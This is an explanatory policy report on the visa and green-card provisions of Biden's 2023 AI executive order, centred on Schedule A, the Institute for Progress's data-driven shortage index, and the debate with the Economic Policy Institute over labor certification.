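# Jeremy Neufeld on the immigration provisions of Biden's 2023 AI executive order

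## What the 2023 order told immigration agencies to do

Jeremy Neufeld is director of immigration policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, and was previously an immigration policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. Neufeld's research is about making the United States more competitive by recruiting and keeping top talent from abroad, according to *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026), given to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), which instructed federal agencies on the development and use of artificial intelligence. Section 5.1 of the order deals with visas and green cards.

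*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) says the immigration provisions were meant to bring AI talent to the United States "not just to study, but to stay", so that American companies would build the technology. Lawfare cites IFP research on Forbes's list of 50 promising AI startups, which found that 60 percent of the US-based companies had at least one immigrant co-founder. It also notes that six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design underlying modern language models, were born outside the country. These figures show how much the industry has owed to immigrants, but they are a weaker guide to how many more would come or stay if the rules were easier.

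A president cannot change immigration law by executive order, so Biden could only tell agencies how to use powers Congress had already given them. The value of those powers depends on where in the immigration process they apply.

### From a temporary visa to a green card

A skilled foreign worker typically starts on a temporary visa: an F-1 as a student, a J-1 as an exchange visitor, or an H-1B for a job in a specialty occupation. Congress caps new H-1B slots at 85,000 a year for most employers. *The Case for Updating Schedule A* (Esterline 2022) reports that employers submitted more than 480,000 registrations for fiscal year 2023 and that the government selected about a quarter of them to proceed. The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in science, business and some other fields, has no cap but much stricter requirements.

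Employment-based green cards, which grant permanent residence through work, come in numbered categories. EB-1 includes people of extraordinary ability, EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 is mainly for skilled workers and professionals. Congress limits how many of these green cards the government may issue each year and how many may go to people from any one country. These limits create a queue. Esterline cites a State Department count of nearly 172,000 approved immigrant workers who were still waiting. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, argues that rigid caps and narrow categories have made temporary visas the de facto system for recruiting and retaining skilled people.

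Most EB-2 and EB-3 cases also need labor certification, known as PERM after the system that handles it. According to the Department of Labor's *Labor Certification for Permanent Employment of Foreign Workers in the United States* (2023), the law bars a foreign worker in these categories unless the Secretary of Labor certifies that too few US workers in the area are able, willing, qualified and available for the job, and that hiring the foreign worker will not harm the wages and working conditions of US workers in similar jobs.

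The employer first asks the Labor Department for a prevailing wage determination, which sets the going rate for the job. It then advertises the position. If it finds no suitable US worker, it applies for certification. Once it has the certification, it petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the Homeland Security agency that decides such cases. An approved worker gets a green card only when one is available under the annual limits.

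In April 2023, the wage determination took over 200 days on average and the certification almost 300 more, according to Labor Department figures in the Institute for Progress' *Coalition of Experts Urges DOL to Update the Schedule A Shortage List* (2023). Together they took around 500 days, not counting the recruitment or the petition to USCIS. Esterline found that one USCIS center needed 17 months to process skilled-worker and professional petitions in September 2022, up from five to seven months three years earlier. Someone already in the country on an H-1B can usually keep working in the meantime, but a recruit abroad with no temporary visa has to wait.

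### Schedule A

Schedule A is a list of jobs for which the Labor Department has decided in advance that both legal tests are met. An employer filling one of these jobs does not have to test the labor market or apply to the department for certification, and sends its paperwork directly to USCIS with the petition. Group I covers shortage occupations, and Group II covers people of exceptional ability in the sciences and arts.

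The employer still needs the wage determination, so the shortcut removes only some of the delay. In 2022, Esterline estimated that it would save six months or more. *Schedule A Updates Are Needed*, by FWD.us, an advocacy group that favors more immigration, used processing times from January 2024 and concluded that some workers could start more than a year sooner.

Schedule A changes the order and speed of green card cases but doesn't add green cards. FWD.us acknowledges that workers who use it may still wait because of the annual and country limits. In the paper that introduced its Help Wanted Index, which ranks occupations by signs of shortage, the Institute for Progress describes the list as a way to direct a fixed number of green cards to where the economy most needs them. When demand exceeds the cap, a faster path for one occupation means a longer wait for somebody else, and a worker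 from a country that has already reached its limit gains little. The case for a longer list therefore depends on the claim that the government can tell which occupations should go first.

The Labor Department created Schedule A in 1965. The first version was broad and, according to Esterline, included nurses, people with advanced degrees and at least two years of work experience, and people with bachelor's degrees in certain science and engineering fields. By 1971 the list had narrowed to dietetics, medicine and surgery, nursing, pharmacy, physical therapy and religious services. The department says that in those decades its staff based the list on extensive analysis of labor supply and demand and reviewed it regularly.

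The last substantial change to Schedule A came in 1991, after Congress created new categories of employment-based visas with their own requirements, which made several entries redundant. Since then Group I has consisted of professional nurses and physical therapists. The department's last official revision, in 2004, only extended Group II to the performing arts and clarified the qualifications for nurses. Software developers, listed first in Esterline's table of the occupations the department certified most often between 2017 and 2021, have had to go through PERM case by case.

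### The campaign before the order

On June 28, 2023, four months before the order, a coalition including IFP wrote to Julie Su, the acting Secretary of Labor, asking the department to update the Group I list every year through an objective, data-driven process. The Niskanen Center (2023) counts 22 organizations and 11 individuals as signatories. It names IFP as one of the five groups that led the effort, along with itself, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, the American Immigration Council and Labor Mobility Partnerships. IFP signed as an organization, but Neufeld did not sign as an individual, so the letter is evidence of IFP's position rather than of his own wording.

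The letter did not mention AI. It justified its request by citing the ratio of job openings to unemployed people, which was the highest the Bureau of Labor Statistics had ever recorded, and the age of the list, which predated many present-day jobs. It also stressed that the change would require only a new regulation, with no vote in Congress and no increase or decrease in the number of green cards. This narrow scope helped politically but limited what the reform could achieve. The labor market argument was more fragile because tight labor markets don't last, though the department could remove jobs as well as add them if it revised the list every year.

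### The text of section 5.1

Section 5.1 has seven lettered clauses, addressed to the Departments of State, Homeland Security and Labor. Most of them cover more than the AI named in the order's title. They also apply to "critical and emerging technologies," which the order defines using a White House list from February 2022. The deadlines are counted from October 30, 2023.

| Clause | Department | Deadline | Verb | Subject |
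|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | State, Homeland Security | 90 days | shall take appropriate steps | Faster visa processing and enough visa appointments |
| (b) | State | 120 days | shall consider | New criteria for the Skills List; updates to the 2009 list; a domestic visa renewal program |
| (c)(i) | State | 180 days | shall consider | A rule opening domestic renewal to J-1 research scholars and F-1 students in STEM |
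| (c)(ii) | State | 180 days | shall establish | A program to find and attract talent overseas, as law and funds allow |
| (d)(i) | Homeland Security | 180 days | shall review and initiate | Any policy changes it finds necessary for O-1A, EB-1, EB-2 and startup founders |
| (d)(ii) | Homeland Security | 180 days | shall continue | The rulemaking to modernize the H-1B program |
| (d)(ii) | Homeland Security | 180 days | shall consider | A rule to ease the move to permanent residence from within the country |
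| (e) | Labor | 45 days | shall publish | A request for information on Schedule A |
| (f) | State, Homeland Security | none | shall use | Discretionary powers to support and attract people with special skills |
| (g) | Homeland Security | 120 days | shall develop and publish | A multilingual guide to visa options and a report on how AI experts have used the system |

Every clause contains "shall", but what an agency must do depends on the verb that follows. An agency told to publish something must publish it, while one told to consider something can comply by thinking it over and then doing nothing. Some of this caution is ordinary legal drafting, because a department that must take public comment before changing a rule cannot promise the result. Even so, the order told agencies only to consider some of the changes that mattered most to the people affected.

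The order asked the State Department only to consider new criteria for the Skills List and updates to it. The list pairs countries with fields of expertise, and J-1 visitors whose country and field are paired on it must go home for two years before they can seek long-term status in the United States. Removing a country or field from the list could allow researchers to stay who would otherwise have to leave. The order also asked the department only to consider domestic visa renewal, which lets people renew a visa without traveling to a consulate abroad.

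The order gave Homeland Security firmer instructions. The department had to continue work on an H-1B rule it was already preparing and review the O-1A, EB-1 and EB-2 categories, though the Secretary could decide which changes, if any, were "necessary and appropriate". The review was probably the quickest tool in the section, since an agency can often clarify who qualifies for an existing category through guidance, without writing a new rule. Law360's *Biden AI Order Could Ease Some Tech Immigration Woes* (2023) said a proposal to help officials identify AI experts who qualify for O and EB visas could have an immediate impact.

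The clause on Schedule A set the shortest deadline in the section but required one of the weakest outcomes. The Labor Department had to issue a request for information (RFI), a formal call for public comment that an agency may issue before it proposes a rule. It had to ask the public, including industry and worker advocates, which occupations were short of US workers, but it did not have to add any of them to the list or even propose doing so. The clause mentioned only the first of the two legal tests, the shortage of workers, and omitted the second, the effect on wages and working conditions. The department included the second test in the RFI, which it published on December 21, 2023, a week late, with comments due by February 20, 2024.

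The clause resembles the June letter in that it covers "additional occupations across the economy" as well as AI and other STEM jobs. An order on AI had therefore raised a question about the whole labor market, which IFP and its partners had wanted the department to take up. The resemblance does not prove that the coalition helped draft the clause.

The first press coverage focused on the limits of executive power. Law360 pointed out that only Congress could increase the number of green cards and that the order would not relieve shortages of tech workers unless the agencies moved quickly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden AI Vision Centers Global Talent Hunt As Congress Stalls* (2023), advocates called the immigration provisions a breakthrough but warned that Congress would have to pass legislation to make the benefits last.

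### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and the instructions in section 5.1 lapsed. Rules and guidance that agencies had already issued did not automatically lapse with them. A regulation gets its legal force from the statute that authorizes it, and an agency must normally go through a new rulemaking to repeal it. Guidance also remains in place until an official withdraws it, though that is easier to do.

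Trump's next order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, reflected the same understanding. It directed officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and directed agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them or propose doing so. It also covered cases where agencies could not finish immediately. The new Skills List, which the State Department had issued in December 2024, therefore did not lapse when Biden's order was revoked. The Labor Department had collected comments on Schedule A but had not changed the list, so there was nothing to rescind. *Green card overhaul raises alarm for hospitals recruiting foreign nurses* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department proposed eliminating Schedule A, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

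## The proposal to choose shortage occupations from labor market data

On December 14, 2023, a week before the Labor Department published its request for information, IFP released a detailed answer to it, *Help Wanted* (Milliken, Neufeld and Wright, 2023). The paper proposed that the department rank occupations using labor market data and put the highest-ranked ones on Schedule A.

They first argue that employers' complaints are unreliable evidence of a shortage. Some employers struggle to hire because the job takes years to learn, while others report shortages without having tried higher pay or better conditions. A department that relies on testimony cannot easily distinguish these cases, and it is exposed to lobbying both for and against listing an occupation. Milliken and colleagues attribute much of the list's decline before the 1990s to campaigns to keep out particular groups, such as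 foreign physicians. They do not think PERM produces good evidence either, because it requires employers to advertise in newspapers and take other steps that differ from how they normally recruit.

The department could use published statistics to reject claims of shortage as well as accept them. Regularly removing occupations from the list would also protect US workers, because an outdated list lets employers skip the labor market test for jobs that are no longer hard to fill. *Helping Tackle Labor Shortages with Data*, a Center for Global Development blog post from the same day, suggests that the department settle the method in a single rulemaking and then revise the list without changing the regulation each time.

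### Three meanings of "shortage"

Economists say an occupation has a shortage when employers want more workers than are available at the going wage. In a competitive market this should not last, because employers raise pay until the gap closes. Milliken and colleagues describe several exceptions. Demand can keep growing faster than people can train for the job, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in 1959 was true of engineers and scientists. Limits on training can hold down supply, as a moratorium on medical school enrollment once did for doctors. In health care, third parties often set pay, which slows the market's response.

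By a "shortage," employers often mean only that they cannot fill jobs at the pay they are offering. Sometimes foreign competition prevents them from paying more, and sometimes they prefer not to compete for staff. Politicians and the public tend to mean that the country would be better off with more surgeons or semiconductor engineers, whatever the state of the labor market. This "social demand" shortage arises when an occupation has large spillovers, which are benefits to people other than the employer, the worker and the customers.

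The statute does not use the word "shortage". It sets only the two tests of labor certification, which are that too few US workers are available and that hiring from abroad would not harm the pay and conditions of US workers in similar jobs. The economist's definition comes closest to meeting both tests. An employer who cannot hire because it pays too little might pass the first test but should fail the second, since recruiting abroad would let it avoid raising pay.

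Milliken and colleagues argue that the department could reasonably read the first test to include social demand. The wording leaves some room for that reading because it does not specify what the supply of workers must be sufficient for. But the second test would still apply, and an occupation can be valuable to society while its wages stagnate. The researchers left social demand for future research and designed their index to find occupations where demand is growing faster than supply.

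Even on that narrower reading, the index is an imperfect match for the law. None of its indicators measures what happens to US workers' pay when employers hire from abroad. Milliken and colleagues infer that such hiring will do little harm where wages are rising and few people are out of work. That is reasonable, but the hiring could still slow the raises that a shortage would otherwise produce. The index is also national, while the first test refers to the job's location. They wanted regional versions but found the survey samples too small. The department has used geography before, when it tied health entries on Schedule A to areas short of health workers in 1980.

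### How the index works

The Help Wanted Index covers about 400 occupations and uses ten indicators. Most of the data come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. One indicator uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), a smaller monthly survey, and another uses job postings collected by Lightcast, a private company.

| Indicator | Source | Sign of shortage |
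|---|---|---|
| Change in median wage over one year | ACS | Higher |
| Change in median wage over three years | ACS | Higher |
| Job postings per worker | Lightcast and ACS | Higher |
| Change in employment over one year | ACS | Higher |
| Change in median paid hours over three years | ACS | Higher |
| Share of the occupation's workers who are unemployed or inactive | ACS | Lower |
| Unemployment rate | ACS | Lower |
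| Unemployment rate three years earlier | ACS | Lower |
| Share of workers who change jobs within a year | CPS | Higher |
| Income premium, after adjusting for age, region, sex and industry | ACS | Higher |

The Lightcast postings are proprietary, although the Center for Global Development's post describes the data as publicly available. The Labor Department would have to buy the postings, find a substitute or do without them. It would also need to check the calculations, because an appendix to the Institute for Progress paper treats higher unemployment as a sign of shortage. This contradicts the main text and is probably a drafting error.

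The method ranks every occupation on each indicator, with rank 1 for the strongest sign of shortage. It then takes the simple average of each occupation's ranks, and the occupation with the lowest average comes first. The table below shows the calculation for three invented occupations, with invented figures and only four indicators. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Invented occupation | Three-year wage growth | Postings per 100 workers | Unemployment | Changed jobs in a year | Average rank |
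|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor surveyors | 14% (1) | 6 (2) | 2.4% (2) | 8% (2) | 1.75 |
| Kiln operators | 4% (3) | 9 (1) | 6.0% (3) | 12% (1) | 2.00 |
| Map librarians | 9% (2) | 2 (3) | 1.5% (1) | 5% (3) | 2.25 |

Kiln operators have the most job postings and the most turnover, so their employers would probably say there is a shortage. But their wages have barely risen and many of them are out of work, so they come second. Waiters are a similar case in the real index. They change jobs very often, but no other indicator suggests a shortage. A drawback of using ranks is that they ignore the size of the differences. Harbor surveyors would get the same score whether their wages had risen by 10 percent or 40 percent.

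Milliken and colleagues gave every indicator the same weight, following the UK's Migration Advisory Committee, a panel of academics that advises the government and had found no developed theory for choosing weights. Three of the ten indicators measure how many people are out of work and only two measure wage growth, so equal weighting makes joblessness count for more than rising wages.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) later changed its position on this point. It filed its own response to the request for information on May 13, 2024 (Institute for Progress 2024). According to IFP's later analysis of all the comments, its response recommended the ACS and CPS as sources and proposed nine of the index's ten indicators. The analysis does not list IFP among the supporters of the tenth, employment growth, though this may be an oversight. In the analysis, IFP also recommends making wage trends the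 core of any method, because both supporters and opponents of a longer list trusted them. That would substantially change the index, in which wage growth makes up a fifth of the score.

### Where the list stops

Milliken and colleagues tied the length of the list to the state of the labor market, because a fixed number of occupations would treat large and small occupations alike and would stay the same in booms and recessions. They calculated the share of the workforce in occupations with unemployment below 1.8 percent, which was about 8 percent in 2021. They then added occupations from the top of the ranking until the list covered about the same share of the workforce.

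Occupations with low unemployment determine the length of the list, but they do not automatically get a place on it. Suppose that harbor surveyors and map librarians each make up 20 percent of the invented workforce and kiln operators make up the other 60 percent. Only map librarians have unemployment below 1.8 percent, so the list may cover 20 percent of workers. Harbor surveyors rank first and fill that 20 percent, so map librarians are left out.

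Milliken and colleagues acknowledge that 1.8 percent is arbitrary. They compare their list with one from a study the economist Malcolm Cohen did for a planned update in the 1990s, under which 96 of 193 occupations would have qualified. Their own cutoff is much stricter, but it also lets one large occupation crowd out several small ones. Registered nurses rank eighth and make up 2.2 percent of the workforce, so they take more than a quarter of the available space.

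### The 28 occupations

With 2021 data, the method produces a list of 28 occupations, most of them in health, science and engineering, or business. Atmospheric and space scientists rank first. The list keeps nurses on Schedule A and adds surgeons, psychologists, physicists, and electrical and electronics engineers. The 28 occupations account for about 6 percent of PERM applications, so most employers who sponsor workers for green cards would have seen no change.

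Some of the results are surprising. Procurement clerks rank second, which Milliken and colleagues attribute to supply chain disruptions during the pandemic. Human resources managers, assistants and other workers all qualify. Physical therapists, who have been on Schedule A for decades, rank 33rd and would lose their place. Physicians, who rank 30th, and computer hardware engineers also miss the cutoff. A slightly looser threshold would admit all three.

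The clerks' second-place ranking conflicts with the method's aim of favoring lasting shortages. The index includes lagged data for that purpose, and IFP argues in its analysis of the comments that permanent immigration is better suited to lasting shortages than to temporary ones. But the clerks had not qualified in any of the earlier years tested, and they ranked second because of a temporary supply chain shock. A worker who received a green card through that listing could stay long after the supply chains had recovered.

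Milliken and colleagues tested their choice of indicators by building a second list modeled on the British method. They dropped two of the nine British indicators for lack of suitable US data. The second list has 29 occupations, 20 of which are also on the first, and they conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the choice of indicators. The overlap is weaker support for this than it seems, because the Help Wanted Index also includes all seven indicators used for the second list. Adding three more changed eight of the 28 entries on the first list, including registered nurses, the largest occupation on it.

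In October 2023 the Migration Advisory Committee had recommended abolishing the British list, partly because it let employers pay foreign workers less than the usual minimum, which hurt workers in Britain. Milliken and colleagues respond that employers using Schedule A must still pay the prevailing wage, so the British statistics remain useful even if the policy failed.

The method's results change considerably over time. The paper applies it to three earlier years, without the job postings data. The list grows from about 40 occupations in 2013 to about 60 in 2016 and about 90 in 2019, then falls to 28 in 2021. Its length is meant to vary with the economy, but which occupations qualify, and how they rank, also changes a great deal. The table gives the ranks of some occupations that qualified in at least one year, with a dash for years when they did not.

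| Occupation | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners and nurse midwives | 7 | 11 | 24 | 18 |
| Registered nurses | – | 49 | – | 8 |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | – | – | 31 | 13 |
| Procurement clerks | – | – | – | 2 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Dining room attendants and bartender helpers | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| Computer and information research scientists | 38 | – | 32 | – |
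| Programmers, software and web developers | – | – | 43 | – |

Nurse practitioners qualify every time, as an occupation with a lasting shortage should, but registered nurses do not always qualify. If the department had followed the index in 2019, it would have removed registered nurses from Schedule A just before the pandemic, even though that year's list was the longest of the four. Thirteen of the 28 occupations on the 2021 list would not have qualified in 2019.

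Dining room attendants ranked near the top of the index in 2013 and 2016, although Milliken and colleagues cite the low ranks of cooks, dishwashers and waiters in 2021 as evidence that it can resist employers' claims. A list that changed this much would give little certainty to an employer planning to sponsor someone or a worker deciding whether to wait. The department would probably have needed a rule to add an occupation only after it had qualified in several years, and to remove one only after it had failed to qualify in several years.

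### The gap over AI researchers

The 2021 list suits the order's goal of addressing shortages across the economy much better than its goals for AI, because it includes no computer occupations. Its closest link to AI is in hardware, through electrical and electronics engineers, who make up over 8 percent of the semiconductor manufacturing workforce.

Milliken and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses AI researchers. They attribute this to spillovers, because AI researchers probably create large benefits for others that the index does not count. An AI researcher whose discovery helps thousands of other firms affects the ranking only through the researcher's own labor market.

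In March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, Neufeld co-signed a comment on the new administration's planned AI strategy. In *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, Oschinski, Feldgoise, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) recommended listing AI occupations on Schedule A, among other immigration measures. They argued that, among the main technical AI occupations, the evidence of a persistent shortage was strongest for computer research scientists. Employment in that field had grown by 73 percent and mean wages by 27 percent between 2015 and 2019, according to a 2021 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where two of the four signatories worked.

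The wage figure is more useful than the employment figure. Rapid growth in employment shows that demand was rising, but also that employers were finding people to hire. A 27 percent rise in pay over four years, about four times the national average, suggests that employers had to compete hard for workers. This fits the economist's account of an occupation where training takes too long for supply to keep up. But the data were more than five years old when Neufeld and the other signatories used them, and ended three years before the release of ChatGPT.

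The two positions are compatible, but they rest on different arguments. In 2023 Neufeld and his coauthors said that labor market data fail to capture the value of AI researchers. In 2025 he and a different group used labor market data to argue that the closest official occupation had a shortage. The index partly supports the later claim, since computer research scientists qualified in 2019, the last year of the wage figures. Their absence in 2021 proves little, because a rank of 32nd would not have been high enough for that year's shorter list. Their absence in 2016 is harder to reconcile with a persistent shortage, because about 60 occupations qualified that year.

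*Help Wanted* and the 2025 comment are also in tension over procedure. The appeal of *Help Wanted* was that the department would choose occupations according to a ranking. The 2025 comment starts with a field that its signatories consider important and asks the department to include it. That is a legitimate way to set priorities for a fixed number of green cards, but it requires a judgment about the national interest, which the index was designed to avoid.

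An index that counted spillovers would need a way to measure them. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP)'s summaries of the public comments, Arizona State University suggested looking at people who had recently patented or published their work. IFP classifies those data as not readily available. They would also undercount researchers whose employers keep their work secret, which is a serious limitation in commercial AI.

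The index would need better categories too. "Computer and information research scientists" includes many people who do not work on AI and leaves out some who do, because they have other job titles. The department could instead define the group by skills or degrees, as it did in the first version of Schedule A. Milliken and colleagues chose occupations because the government collects far more data on them than on skills or degrees.

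Finally, someone would have to decide how much weight to give spillovers. Adding them as an eleventh indicator with equal weight would make little difference. An occupation with an average rank of 100 on the existing ten would improve only to 91, even if it ranked first for spillovers. A larger weight could bring AI researchers onto the list, but the choice of weight would then largely determine the result.

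Other governments make this judgment separately. The Migration Advisory Committee used statistics to identify shortages, then considered evidence from employers and others on whether immigration was a sensible response. Singapore requires an occupation to be both strategically important and in shortage, and its list includes AI jobs. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed something similar for Schedule A. It called IFP's paper a rigorous proof of concept but wanted qualitative analysis alongside the data, with an independent body recommending changes every two years. That body could consider the value of AI research directly, though employers would again have a reason to lobby it.

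## Objections to the shortage list and what the Labor Department did

In its request for information (RFI), the Department of Labor asked the public how to identify shortage occupations in a "reliable, objective, and transparent" way. It asked which data it could use besides the main federal surveys, how to measure the severity of a shortage, and how to turn the results into a list. It also asked whether the list should include skilled technical jobs and occupations outside STEM.

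The department wrote that the American Community Survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and similar sources could not reveal shortages on their own, because they record only the demand that employers have already met. They count employed nurses, for example, but not unfilled nursing jobs. IFP's index relies mostly on these surveys and infers unmet demand from its effects, such as rising pay and low unemployment.

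The department extended the comment deadline from February 20 to May 13, 2024. It received 2,036 comments, according to IFP, which read them all and classed 151 as substantive because they gave sources or developed an argument. Of those, 53 percent (about 80) favored updating Schedule A and 47 percent (about 71) opposed it. If five supporters had switched sides, a majority would have opposed the update. IFP, which decided which comments were substantive, had campaigned for the update. Organizations sent only 96 of the 2,036 comments, and six of those came from unions or workers' rights groups.

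Few commenters asked for help with AI. Of the 166 comments that proposed specific occupations, 61 named jobs in science and engineering, 50 in health care and only nine in information technology. The American Hospital Association (2024) wanted the department to keep nurses and physical therapists on the list and to consider adding doctors and pharmacists. Hospitals had reason to be wary of a longer list, because engineers whose applications moved faster would compete with nurses for the same green cards.

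### The labor market test as a protection

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI, 2024), a Washington think tank concerned with low- and middle-income workers, filed a detailed case against expanding the shortage list. EPI sees the labor market test as a safeguard because it gives US workers a chance to apply before an employer sponsors someone from abroad. It argues that employers who can skip the test have less reason to raise pay, improve conditions or train people, the changes that normally end a shortage. EPI therefore wants the department to waive the test only on "clear and convincing evidence."

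The argument is stronger because skilled workers who get green cards usually start on an H-1B, an L-1 visa for transfers within a company, or a student visa with permission to work. EPI notes that employers do not have to test the labor market for any of these. For many jobs, labor certification is the first time the employer has to advertise to US workers, so if Schedule A covered those occupations, employers would never have to check whether a US worker wanted the job.

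IFP responds that the delay also harms workers. Someone on an H-1B finds it hard to change employers. That becomes easier once an application for permanent residence has been pending for 180 days, but for most workers the 180 days cannot start until the Labor Department has certified the job. EPI is inconsistent on this point. It calls the waits, which averaged 387 days in May 2024, "unconscionable" and says they prolong employers' control over immigrant workers. Later in the same filing it says the delays do not seem to matter much because most applicants are already working in the country, but those applicants are the ones who have trouble changing employers while they wait.

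EPI would rather fix the labor certification process than bypass it. The office that handles it had 49 percent more work in 2023 than in 2012, by EPI's count, while its funding fell by about 4 percent after inflation. EPI wants Congress to raise that funding by 50 to 75 percent or let the office charge fees. This would shorten the wait while keeping the test, but it requires Congress to act, which IFP's proposal was designed to avoid.

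It is less clear how much the test protects anyone. EPI cites two settlements with large sponsors of green cards. The government accused Meta of recruiting in ways meant to deter US applicants, and it alleged that Apple left PERM jobs off its external jobs site and made applicants mail in paper forms. EPI suspects that such companies want a longer Schedule A because they would fail an honest test. That may be right, but the cases also show how easily an employer could get around the existing test, so they support the argument in *Help Wanted* that PERM produces poor evidence of shortages as much as they support EPI's wish to keep it.

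EPI also argues that the required wages are too low. The Labor Department sets four prevailing wage levels for each occupation and area, the lowest two at the 17th and 34th percentiles of local wages. EPI found that 49 percent of the jobs certified in fiscal year 2023 were at those two levels, though the categories in its breakdown add up to only 88 percent of the total. It wants employers that use Schedule A to pay at least the fourth level, the 67th percentile.

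IFP objects that this would often require employers to pay immigrants more than Americans with the same experience, since the median wage for an occupation is higher than the going rate for someone starting out. But it suggests that the department consider keeping the test for lower-level jobs, even in occupations with rising wages.

This disagreement affects how much weight to give the British experience. The Migration Advisory Committee wanted the UK to abolish its shortage list partly because of low pay, and Neufeld and his coauthors used the prevailing wage to distinguish Schedule A from that list. The distinction is real, but a wage at the 17th percentile is a low floor. That does little harm if the jobs really are junior, but EPI says employers choose the wage level themselves, with little oversight.

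### Whether the data can identify a shortage

EPI's other objections are that the data are out of date, that surveys define occupations inconsistently, that the resulting list depends too much on the analyst's assumptions, and that numbers alone leave out what employers and workers know.

IFP answers the objection about the age of the data by saying that PERM's own delays are about as long as the lags in federal surveys. It also suggests listing only occupations that qualify in consecutive years. This rule is a good answer, but it would probably produce a shorter list than the one in *Help Wanted*, because the index's results changed so much over time.

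The problem of definitions is harder to answer. EPI gives the example of electrical and electronics engineers, who are one category in the CPS and two in the government's main wage survey. Demand for electrical engineers tends to follow the electric utilities, and demand for electronics engineers follows the electronics industry, so one group can be in recession while the other is fully employed. The CPS also puts 18 percent of computer workers in a catch-all category, compared with 9 percent in the wage survey. Vague boundaries would let an employer relabel a job to match a listed occupation, a particular risk in computing, where workers rarely need a license. IFP says that government often has to work with imperfectly matched data and that several sources can corroborate one another, which is true in general but does not solve the problem with the engineers.

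EPI and IFP even disagree about what the British committee learned. EPI says evidence from employers and unions was often decisive and let the committee distinguish, for example, a shortage of math teachers from a shortage of secondary teachers in general. IFP says committee members told it that this evidence took the most resources to gather and was the least useful, because it came from biased sources. Both accounts could be true. Testimony is a poor way to establish that a shortage exists, but it may be the only way to find one within a broad official category, such as the one that includes AI researchers.

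To show how much the list depends on assumptions, EPI used IFP's own online tool, which lets users build a version of Schedule A by changing its settings. IFP responded by choosing all 11 settings at random, repeating this 1,000 times and comparing the lists. Electrical and electronics engineers, surgeons, and astronomers and physicists appeared on at least two-thirds of the lists. More than 88 percent of occupations appeared on fewer than half, and 20 percent, including welders and waiters, never appeared.

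The 88 percent figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. If the department drew 28 of about 400 occupations by lottery each time, every occupation would appear on roughly 7 percent of the lists. All of them would then appear on fewer than half, even though the method was completely arbitrary. The other two results are better evidence, because a lottery would almost never put the same occupation on two-thirds of the lists or leave one off all 1,000.

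That leaves about 270 occupations that appeared at least once but on fewer than half of the lists. Some may have appeared only a few times, and the department could safely leave those out. But whether an occupation on 40 percent of the lists qualifies depends on choices that reasonable analysts would make differently. IFP's figures do not separate these two groups. The test shows that the method reliably includes some occupations and excludes others, but EPI's objection still holds for the occupations in between, which employers and unions would fight over.

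IFP adds that nobody would choose the settings at random in practice, and that the department could build such checks into its method. It could, for instance, list only the occupations that appear in most simulations. But this would not solve the problem with the engineers, who pass IFP's test comfortably. Every simulated list treats them as one occupation, so changing the settings cannot reveal that only half of the category has a shortage.

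### Agreement about wages

Opponents were more willing to accept a data-driven test than their conclusions suggest. IFP says that the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration, wanted the department to judge shortages by wage trends, the number of Americans with relevant degrees, and the share of them working in the field. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, also trusted wages more than vacancies, since a job may be vacant only because the employer's offer is poor.

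Both groups were also cautious about unemployment rates. The Center for Immigration Studies noted that people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed. The AFL-CIO observed that STEM graduates can often find jobs in other fields, so few of them are unemployed even when STEM jobs are scarce. It proposed counting layoffs as evidence against a shortage, which IFP thought reasonable as long as the department did not confuse layoffs with people quitting for better jobs.

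IFP, which took up the opponents' emphasis on wages, argued that anyone who says the data show no shortage must accept that data can settle the question. This is awkward for EPI, which says both that the evidence disproves a general STEM shortage and that the department's data are not good enough to identify one. The two claims are compatible only if the burden of proof falls on those who want to waive the test, as EPI believes it does. EPI therefore treats weak data as a reason to keep the test, while IFP asks whether a flawed index would be better than the flawed status quo.

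A wage-based method might not have helped the technology industry much. EPI quotes a 2022 article in which Ron Hira, one of its regular coauthors, found that pay in the major STEM categories rose more slowly between 2016 and 2021 than pay for all full-time workers. Pay can still rise fast in a specialty within those broad categories, as it did for computer research scientists in the late 2010s. But software developers, who make up a large share of PERM cases, might well have failed a wage test. EPI also rejects any formula that adds and removes occupations automatically, so agreeing on the best indicator would not have settled who decides which occupations to list.

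### No rule under Biden

The Labor Department never proposed a new method or a longer list while Biden was in office. In January 2025, two Jackson Lewis lawyers wrote in *Missed Opportunity* (Hause and Ombok 2025) that the effort was "dead," at least for the time being, and did not seem to be among the department's priorities. They describe it as a proposed rule, but the department had only issued the RFI, which was all the order required.

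Comments closed eight months before the end of Biden's term. In that time, the department would have had to design a method, propose it, take a second round of comments and issue a final rule. The short timeline helps explain why the department didn't issue a final rule, but it explains less well why it didn't propose one. PERM cases were by then taking around 15 months.

### The proposal to end Schedule A

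On November 17, 2026, under President Trump, the department proposed to abolish the list as part of a wider rewrite of PERM. LawFuel's *Labor Department Proposes to Rebuild the PERM Labor Market Test* (2026) describes a single set of recruitment steps for every occupation and a requirement to submit all US applicants' résumés. An employer would not be able to get certification if it had laid off workers in the same occupation and area within the previous two years. Much of this resembles the stricter test that EPI asked for in 2024, when it complained that the largest sponsors of green cards were also laying off thousands of people. According to IANS's *US proposes tougher green-card hiring checks* (2026), some recruitment would have to run for at least 90 days.

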